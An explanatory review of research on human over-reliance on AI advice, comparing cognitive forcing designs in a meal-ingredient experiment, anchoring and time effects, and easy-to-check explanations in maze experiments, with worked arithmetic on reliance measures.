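# Do explanations that invite deliberation reduce over-reliance on AI advice, and does more time weaken anchoring on it?

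## Over-reliance, deliberation and anchoring: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting it when it is wrong, as when a doctor adopts a program's mistaken diagnosis or a programmer accepts suggested code with a security hole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. Researchers already distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little) in the 1990s, and experiments with AI advisers multiplied around 2020.

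Researchers have put much of their hope in two remedies for over-reliance on AI advice. One is to add an explanation, meaning any reasons, evidence or highlighted features, and to present it so that people reason about the case themselves. The other is to give people more time, so that they might anchor less on the AI's answer. Whether either remedy works depends to a surprising degree on which outcome researchers measure.

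### The standard experiment

A participant, usually a layperson recruited online, judges a series of cases, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or whether a student will pass. For each case, an AI recommends an answer and the participant makes the final decision. This setup comes from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and remains responsible for the outcome.

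The experimenters know the right answer to every case and often decide in advance where the AI will go wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to improve photographed meals with the help of an AI that recognised the crucial ingredient 75% of the time. They simulated the AI so that they could control the kind and number of its errors. Planning the errors is also practical, because an AI that is right 95% of the time errs only about once in twenty cases, which gives researchers few chances to observe how people respond to wrong advice.

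In a concurrent design, participants see the advice together with the case. In a sequential design, they first answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the sequential design in 20 and the concurrent design in four (some studies used both). Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers as participants. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, complain that the field largely neglects to reproduce realistic decisions. The complaint is fair, because a crowd worker paid a few dollars to judge meals knows less than a dietitian and has much less at stake.

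### Two error rates

Under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Suppose an AI advises a person on 100 yes-or-no questions and gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is the share of the 20 wrong answers that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of the 80 right answers that the person rejects.

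| Person | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Distrusts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Follows a random half | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Discriminates, imperfectly | 8 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 10% | 30% | 86 |

The person who distrusts all the advice never over-relies on the AI but makes 80 mistakes. Only the person who tries to tell right advice from wrong does better than the AI would have done alone, and that person still accepts nearly a third of the wrong advice.

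Milder distrust has the same defect. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens when someone cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the person follows a share *A* of its advice indiscriminately, the expected share of correct decisions is

*A·p* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)·*A*.

For any AI that does better than chance, the share of correct decisions rises with *A*, and with *p* = 0.8 it is 0.2 + 0.6*A*. If an interface makes people warier, so that they follow 60% of the advice instead of 90%, over-reliance falls from 90% to 60%, but correct decisions also fall, from 74 to 56 in every hundred. The AI makes only 20 errors in 100 decisions, so a person who rejects its advice more than 40 times must reject more good advice than bad, and will do worse than the AI alone however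 well they choose.

The opposite mistake is to look only at a combined score. When most of the advice is right, people who follow more of it will score better. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people spot errors. Showing that a remedy improves judgement requires both the rate at which people follow wrong advice and the rate at which they reject right advice.

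Usage of the term varies. Schoeffer and colleagues also speak of over-reliance when a person follows more pieces of advice in total than the AI gets right. By that standard, someone who follows a random 80 of the 100 shows no over-reliance, although they will on average accept 16 of the 20 errors. Buçinca and colleagues measure it case by case, as the percentage of agreement with the AI when it is wrong, which is more useful for judging explanations. The yes-or-no arithmetic does not fully fit their task, because participants had some ten ingredients to choose from and could reject the wrong suggestion but then make a different mistake. A fall in over-reliance therefore need not bring an equal rise in correct answers.

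Some AI errors are impossible to catch. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow its advice if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never otherwise. Thinking about individual cases can help only if something in the case or the explanation reveals the error.

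### What a first answer reveals

Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of its influence, since a person may have already reached the same conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record each person's answer before showing the advice and exclude cases where the two match. They then compute two ratios, which later work such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) adopted. Relative AI reliance is how often the person ends up right when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person stays right when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

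In the same 100 cases, suppose the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Where the AI is right, the person starts out wrong 20 times and corrects 15 of these answers, so relative AI reliance is 75%. Where the AI is wrong, the person starts out right 12 times and keeps the right answer 6 times, so relative self-reliance is 50%. In the other 8 cases where the AI is wrong, the person independently makes the same mistake. The plain over-reliance rate includes these 8 cases, which makes it 14 out of 20, or 70%, although the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 6 times.

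For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half.

However, requiring people to answer before they see the advice is itself a way of making them think, and Buçinca and colleagues tested it as a remedy for over-reliance. It may also tie people to their first guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. A sequential experiment therefore gives some of the treatment to everyone, including the comparison group, and its results may not carry over to a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

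Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these measures, because trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. Someone may doubt a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI (r = 0.425), and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Reliance is harder to measure in conversation because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, a chatbot's answer may be partly right, and its influence may build up over many turns without any single moment at which the user accepts or rejects it.

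### Fast and deliberate thinking

To explain why people accept wrong advice even when they can see the reasons for it, most researchers in this field start from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful deliberation (often called "System 1" and "System 2"). De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, illustrates the difference with two trays of marbles. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. Many people choose the large tray because nine red marbles look better than one, although the chance of winning is 9% with the large tray and 10% with the small one.

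Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version of dual-process theory in which fast processes supply a default answer that stands unless deliberation intervenes. Deliberation uses working memory and lets a person consider a possibility ("what if the AI has misread this picture?") without yet believing it. This takes effort, which people tend to avoid.

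Buçinca and colleagues apply the idea to AI advice. They argue that users are more likely to form a general view of the AI's competence and act on that than to study each explanation and reject advice whose reasoning looks faulty, as designers had assumed. Users may then treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content, which would increase over-reliance. In the example of the 100 cases, this shortcut is reasonable, because a user who always follows the AI makes 80 correct decisions with almost no work, while a careful reader must go through 100 explanations to find 20 errors. But a general view of the AI cannot show users which particular advice is wrong. This is why researchers are interested in cognitive forcing, which uses features of an interface to interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision.

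The theory gives no general reason to expect that slowing people down will make them right, though it ought to help those who know enough to find the error once they look for it. Evans and Stanovich reject the popular idea that fast answers are wrong and slow ones right. They treat deliberation as usually slow but don't define it by slowness, so a participant who takes forty seconds may have been reasoning or may have been distracted. De Neys goes further and finds no solid basis for the belief that intuition can't reach certain correct answers. He also notes that attempts to suppress deliberation, for instance by time pressure, have often had small effects or none. In studies of cooperation, they raised prosocial choices by 3.1% on average.

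### Anchoring

The case for more time rests on a different finding, known as anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying participants for accuracy did not reduce its effect.

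Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a value considered beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. People can also produce the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence written from 8 down to 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result. Both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

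Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat the AI's answer as such an anchor. If adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and people stop when more accuracy no longer seems worth the time, then people given extra seconds should be able to move further from a wrong answer.

The analogy with AI advice is imperfect because a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, whereas an AI that is right 80% of the time deserves considerable weight, and moving towards its answer is usually sensible. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't allow partial adjustment. Rastogi and colleagues infer anchoring from how often people agree with the AI, but people may also agree with wrong advice because they apply the rule "the AI is usually right" or because they would have made the same mistake unaided. The distinction matters in practice because extra time can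 help people who are still adjusting but not those who have already decided by a rule.

### Three senses of "more time"

"Interaction time" can mean decision time, an enforced pause or length of use, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from each.

Decision time is the number of seconds a person has, or takes, for one decision. In Rastogi and colleagues' set-up, the AI's answer is visible throughout, so any benefit of more time must come from moving away from an anchor already in place. Time allowed and time taken need separate treatment. People take longer over hard cases, so slow decisions may be worse on average even if every additional second helps. Experimenters can separate the effect of time from that of difficulty only by assigning the time themselves.

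An enforced pause is a wait that the interface imposes. In one of their conditions, Buçinca and colleagues showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the advice appeared. During such a wait, the participant has no anchor yet and can form a guess to check the explanation against later. If the pause comes between the advice and the final answer, the participant has already seen the AI's suggestion and may spend the time looking for errors or for reasons to agree.

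Length of use is the number of decisions or sessions a person has already completed with the same system. It can change the person's opinion of the adviser, but it adds no time to any single decision. With feedback, users may learn where the AI tends to fail. Without it, a long run of plausible answers may only strengthen the habit of accepting advice unchecked. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from the dependence that can develop when people spend months handing over tasks they could do themselves and lose practice at them. Raees and Papangelis found that studies have mostly measured one-off interactions and have seldom followed reliance as it develops. Longer use may even shorten decision time, since someone who has found the AI right fifty times in a row will probably spend less time on the next case.

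## Choosing meal ingredients: making people think about the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from emergency medicine, where a doctor may accept the first diagnosis that fits and stop considering others. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that doctors could learn to monitor their own thinking and apply a deliberate check before such an error did harm. Some checks suit any case, and others target a known pitfall in one kind of case.

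Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, treat them as part of a wider family of "forcing functions". The strictest make an error impossible. If a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, for example, nobody there can give one by mistake. The mildest only encourage a better response. Checklists and instructions to look for evidence against one's first impression fall in between.

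*Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* recommends that doctors use a diagnostic time-out, a deliberate pause, to imagine a future in which the current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong. In an example from *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a patient's asthma treatment has not helped. The doctor stops and asks whether the patient has asthma, rather than which drug to add.

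Such checks have had modest success in medicine. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and found small improvements in diagnostic accuracy. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed 28 studies and found mixed results for checklists. Telling participants to consider alternative diagnoses improved accuracy in both experiments that tried it, but warning them about misleading details had no effect. Guided reflection, in which doctors work through a case in set steps, worked best. But Lambe and colleagues could not separate the effect of the steps from that of spending more time on the case, a problem that also arises with AI advice.

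Croskerry's strategies depend on a doctor remembering to use them, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos built their strategies into the interface. One of these closely resembles a habit that Croskerry and colleagues describe among some emergency physicians, who don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves.

### The task and the designs

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove from a menu of about ten, and its replacement from a second menu of about ten. Random guessing would pick the high-carbohydrate ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

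The right replacement had an exact definition. Using a database of flavour molecules, the researchers measured the similarity of two ingredients *A* and *B* as

*F* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in either. They took the ten ingredients most similar in flavour to the original and ranked them by the harmonic mean of *F* and the carbohydrate reduction *C*, which is 2*FC*/(*F* + *C*). The harmonic mean is low unless both values are reasonably high. A substitute that cuts 90% of the carbohydrates but has a flavour similarity of only 10% scores 18%, whereas one with 50% on both counts scores 50%. Nobody can work this out from a photograph. Careful thought can therefore identify the ingredient to remove, but it is much less help in choosing the best replacement.

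The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. When it erred, it had overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest, which was a low-carbohydrate food. For example, if the plate held salmon, rice and green beans, an AI that missed the rice would list salmon and beans and suggest a substitute for the beans. The figures beside the substitute may look reasonable, so a person would spot the mistake only by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing that the rice is missing. These errors were systematic in Schemmer and colleagues' terms, and an attentive layperson could catch them.

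In the no-AI condition, participants had only the photograph and the menus. Two "simple" designs showed the advice and its explanation immediately, and one of them also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. The other three designs used cognitive forcing:

- **On demand:** the advice and explanation appeared only if the participant pressed a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the advice and explanation and could change the answer.
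- **Wait:** the participant waited 30 seconds for the advice and explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues expected each to work for a different reason. People who ask for advice should be more inclined to read it, people whose answer the AI contradicts should want to know why, and people who have to wait should have time to make a first guess.

They recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. The researchers excluded 49 participants who tried to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55% of the questions and answered no questions correctly. Another 12 saw only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, which left 199. Excluding the 49 was reasonable, but they were nearly a fifth of the recruits, so the results describe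 people who were at least trying, while a real system would also have careless users.

Each participant answered 13 questions with each of two designs. The first question in each set was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. Each person therefore faced only three errors per design, although participants together made 663 decisions with wrong advice shown or available to them.

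### When the AI was wrong

The main comparison is between the two simple designs, pooled together, and the three forcing designs. The percentages are averages that the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, so they do not always add up to exactly 100.

| | No AI | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient, AI wrong** | | | |
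| Correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| **Complete decision, AI wrong** | | | |
| Correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 68% | 65% |
| **All items, AI right or wrong** | | | |
| Found the ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Complete decision correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

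In the meals where the AI's advice was wrong, people working alone found the high-carbohydrate ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the advice with a simple explanation found it 8% of the time. Many of them would evidently have spotted the rice if the AI had not drawn their attention to the beans. Cognitive forcing recovered 19 of the 41 lost percentage points, a substantial improvement but less than half of the loss.

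For the complete decision, forcing also raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9%, but the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was too small to distinguish from chance. The scoring partly explains this weak result. Participants counted as following the AI only if they accepted both the ingredient to remove and the first replacement it suggested. With simple explanations, 64% removed the ingredient that the AI had wrongly chosen, but only 30% also accepted its first replacement. The other 34% are listed in the table as making a different mistake, even though the AI had led them to the wrong ingredient. The ingredient measure is therefore the better guide to over-reliance in this experiment.

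Forcing did not improve performance over all the items, which Buçinca and colleagues had predicted it would. They do not compare the designs on right advice alone, but their averages permit a rough estimate. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the items. If people with simple explanations found the ingredient in 56% of all items and in 8% of those where the AI was wrong, they must have found it in about

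(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

of the items where the AI was right. The same sum gives about 67% for people in the forcing designs. They gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and apparently lost about five where it was right. Since the AI was right three times as often, the loss used up most of the gain. The estimate could be off by a few points, because the published averages come from separate statistical models. Still, it suggests that forcing made people more independent of the AI in general, and only partly better at telling good advice from bad.

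Following the AI every time would have found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, and both groups scored well below that. Whether it is worth rejecting more good suggestions to catch more bad ones depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital might accept a few more rejected good suggestions if it caught more of the dangerous ones. In a diet app with these error rates, forcing people to think about the advice would slow them down and leave their decisions about as good as before.

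### What produced the improvement

With the same explanation, people over-relied less on the AI when the interface delayed or withheld its advice. The experiment can't show whether forcing made people read the explanations or whether reading them contributed nothing, because every AI design included an explanation.

Each forcing design could have worked without anyone studying the AI's reasons. In the on-demand design, participants who never pressed the button never saw the advice, so it could not mislead them. In the update design, people may have kept their first answer because they were attached to it, which would make them resist good advice as well as wrong advice. In the wait design, people had 30 seconds to look at the photograph before the AI directed them elsewhere, and anyone who spotted the rice in that time hardly needed the explanation. All three designs let people look at the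 meal before the advice arrived, which may be why they worked.

The study also does not isolate the effect of waiting, because the published comparison pools all three forcing designs. The fall from 64% to 48% therefore can't be attributed to the 30-second pause alone. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, but with three AI errors per person in each design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Researchers have since tested pauses and delayed advice separately. A pause also gives people extra time and a reason to think, as guided reflection does in the medical studies.

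Here too, a cost-benefit account fits the results about as well as dual-process theory, which inspired the designs. On that account, people check advice when the gain seems worth the effort, and someone who must wait 30 seconds anyway loses no time by looking at the plate.

Each person used two designs, so the first may have affected how they used the second. Someone who began with the update design, for example, might have kept deciding alone even when the advice later appeared immediately. This would make the designs look more alike than they are, so the true effect of forcing could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

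### Do people dislike what helps them?

Other researchers often cite this experiment for a second finding, that people like an interface less when it better protects them from over-relying on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues expected this, partly because studies of teaching had found that students preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, even though they learned more from active ones. After each set of questions, participants rated the system on a five-point scale.

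| Statement rated | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| "I found this task difficult" | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| "The system was complex" | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

On average, people found the forcing designs slightly more complex but no more difficult, and the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. The case for a trade-off rests mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted the AI more, or who were keener to use it again, did worse when it was wrong. This may mean that a demanding interface puts people off, but people who already trust an AI will also follow more of its wrong advice whatever the interface. And because participants gave their ratings after finishing the questions,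 those who spotted the AI's errors may have rated it lower as a result.

A later experiment suggests a different problem, that people may not recognise what helps them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI drew up a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered "what if" questions about how the result would change if the AI altered a key step, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both had no clear advantage and may have been counterproductive.

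So a designer who chose between the two exercises by asking users would have picked the less effective one. The result is also evidence against the idea that forcing works better the more burdensome it is. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the small share of decisions where it is likely to make a large difference. This would limit the annoyance, but it requires a system that can predict when its own advice needs checking.

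### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that an interface that forces people to think might mainly help those who enjoy thinking, and so widen an existing gap in performance. They gave participants a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. The high scorers were already much better at the task, getting the complete decision right in 44% of cases, compared with 23% for the low scorers.

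| Finding the ingredient, AI wrong | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: correct | 8% | 29% |
| High need for cognition: followed the AI | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: correct | 9% | 26% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the AI | 50% | 37% |

The paper concludes that forcing benefited the high scorers more, but it reports no direct test of whether the effects differed between the groups (an interaction test). Both groups found the ingredient far more often with forcing, with similar gains of 21 and 17 points. Over-reliance fell by 20 points among high scorers and 13 points among low scorers, and only the first drop was statistically significant. A significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The clearest sign of unequal benefit is in the complete decision, where correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among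 high scorers and from 3% to only about 6% among low scorers.

With simple explanations, high scorers surprisingly followed the wrong advice more often than low scorers (77% against 50%). Both groups found the right ingredient equally rarely, because low scorers more often made some other mistake (38% against 16%). Enjoying thought therefore did not protect people from following wrong advice when the AI gave its answer with reasons. Forcing lowered high scorers' trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, but did not significantly change low scorers' ratings. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition might therefore accept stricter forcing.

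A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, proposes adapting AI support to each person's need for cognition. One reason it gives is that forcing benefits people who score high on this trait more.

Cau and Spano (2025), of the University of Cagliari, found that an explanation's effect on over-reliance can depend on a person's need for cognition. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* combined data from two experiments in which people approved loans or screened job applicants with an AI's help. Some participants saw a local explanation, which showed how much each detail of the case, such as an applicant's income, had counted towards the recommendation. Others saw a more general account of how the AI decided, such as a rule. When the AI was wrong and had stated low confidence, the local explanation reduced over-reliance from roughly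 28% to 11% among people low in need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among people high in it.

Cau and Spano propose that concrete details help less analytical people resist a doubtful answer, whereas more analytical people study the details and find ways to justify the answer. This would fit the high scorers in the meal experiment, who followed wrong advice so often when they could see its explanation. It also suggests why the timing of thought might matter, since people who reason before they see the advice have nothing yet to justify.

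But the reversal rests on only 133 decisions, fewer than one for each of the 242 participants, and is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). The benefit for low scorers alone is not significant (*p* = 0.10). The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. For the hiring task, the published regression coefficients imply that the local explanation lowered over-reliance from about 81% to 62% among low scorers and raised it from about 67% to 80% among high scorers. These changes are in the same directions as those reported in the paper's text, but the percentages themselves are very different. Everyone in the analysis saw some explanation, so "helped" and "hurt" here are relative to the general account, not to having no explanation.

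In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025), their full account of the loan experiment, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in need for cognition. The experiment had 288 participants, some of whom received advice without an explanation. Cau and Spano deliberately showed the advice at once, without forcing participants to deliberate, so their result doesn't contradict Buçinca and colleagues. They suggest that need for cognition may matter less as tasks become more complex, which would limit its use for deciding who should see which explanation in work such as lending.

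## Solving mazes: explanations that make a wrong answer easy to spot

Every AI design in the meal experiment included an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much an explanation adds to the AI's advice. On average, it adds very little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). People who saw advice with an explanation did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw only the advice by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation of scores is about 10 percentage points, adding an explanation raises the average score by less than one point.

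Even this may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from how the researchers assigned people to groups. The gain was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05, which was not statistically significant, in the low-risk ones. The gain also did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, 0.07 for those that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for those that described what would have changed the AI's answer.

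Haag measured accuracy over all decisions, so a small average gain could hide a change in over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment that used questions from the American law-school admission test. In that experiment, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall improvement.

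Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that researchers had mostly tested explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. Someone answering questions about a passage, for example, may find it as tiring to read the AI's argument as to read the passage. So they looked for a task where checking the AI's answer could be much easier than solving the problem alone.

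### Solve, check or accept

In their cost-benefit account, a person who receives AI advice can solve the problem alone, use the explanation to check the advice, or accept the advice without checking. People weigh the effort of each option against its chance of success, though not necessarily consciously.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and anyone who makes the effort finds the right answer. Accepting all the advice takes no effort but loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points per decision on average. Checking the advice takes some effort every time, plus the effort of solving the problem in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong.

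| Average cost per decision | Solve alone | Check, and solve if the AI is wrong | Accept | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no explanation | 1 | – | 2 | Solve |
| Small maze, explanation easy to check | 1 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 | 2 | Check |
| Large maze, no explanation | 4 | – | 2 | Accept |
| Large maze, explanation easy to check | 4 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3 | 2 | Check |
| Large maze, explanation hard to check | 4 | 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 | 2 | Accept |

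In the small maze, the explanation saves a little effort but can't reduce over-reliance, because the person would have solved the maze anyway. In the large maze, accepting every answer, and so being wrong one time in five, is the best choice unless the explanation is easy to check. A larger reward also changes the choice. If a right answer were worth 30 points, accepting everything would lose an average of 6 points per decision, and even solving the large maze alone would be better.

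Whether people check AI advice depends on how much effort they expect checking to take, and they may misjudge this. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared one group's predictions of the time and effort that simple tasks would take with what another group needed, and found that people overestimated the benefits of using AI. They might therefore accept advice that was worth checking.

### The maze experiments

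Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Participants first practised with feedback, then did the main task without it.

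The five studies had 731 participants in all. The paper's tables give no unit for differences in over-reliance, but the values appear to be log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a person accepts a wrong answer. If so, a difference of 1.74 means that the odds differ by a factor of e^1.74, or about 5.7, which is the difference between accepting 50% of wrong answers and accepting about 15%. In the table below, a positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first, and the credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

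| Comparison | Maze | Difference in log-odds | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only vs highlighted route | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Advice only vs highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Advice only vs highlighted route | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted route | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
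| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| Advice only vs highlighted route, with bonuses | Large | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

In the study of task difficulty, which had 340 participants, highlighted routes clearly reduced over-reliance in the large mazes. They also raised overall accuracy there, which cognitive forcing had not done in the meal experiment. Accuracy probably rose because people could trace a route to confirm right advice as well as to spot wrong advice, so they could reject more errors without becoming warier of the AI in general.

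The evidence that the benefit depends on difficulty is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes, but the interval there includes zero. They predicted no effect in the small mazes, where the interval is so wide that the highlights could have cut the odds of over-reliance almost ninefold or raised them fivefold. The paper reports no direct test of whether the effect was larger in large mazes than in medium ones.

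To make the explanation harder to use, the researchers gave 170 new participants the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high as with the highlighted line. In an exploratory analysis, written directions neither increased nor reduced over-reliance compared with advice alone. This counts against the idea that people see an AI as competent simply because it gives an explanation, since written directions should then have increased over-reliance. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is weaker because the people who saw highlighted routes came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not assign everyone at random.

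Another 31 people saw routes that made the errors in large mazes even more obvious. The line stopped at the wall for 16 of them and turned blue beyond the wall for the other 15. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but with so few people, the true share who would accept at least one could still be as high as 18%. A more serious limitation is that the blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it directly marked the errors. A program that can detect an illegal route could withhold the answer instead, and this design offers little help with errors that no program can detect.

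In a study of large mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus also reduced over-reliance, cutting the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5. This is the best evidence that people choose how much to check, because the bonus changed neither the mazes nor the explanations. At 1 cent, participants evidently accepted errors they could have caught. The highlighted route had a much larger effect than the higher bonus, cutting the odds by a factor of about 12.

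Finally, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people value an explanation. They asked 76 participants to choose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. They took the difference between the final offer and 100 as the explanation's value to the participant. People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one (95% interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, they gave up 19 more credits, or about 2 cents, for a highlighted route than for written directions (10 to 28).

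The exact values are doubtful. Under the updating rule printed in the paper, someone who always chose the explanation would get offers of 50, 25 and then 37.5 credits, when the third offer should have been below 25. The ranking is still informative, because people preferred the explanation that better protected them from over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to prefer less protective designs to cognitive forcing, which demands effort where a highlighted route saves it.

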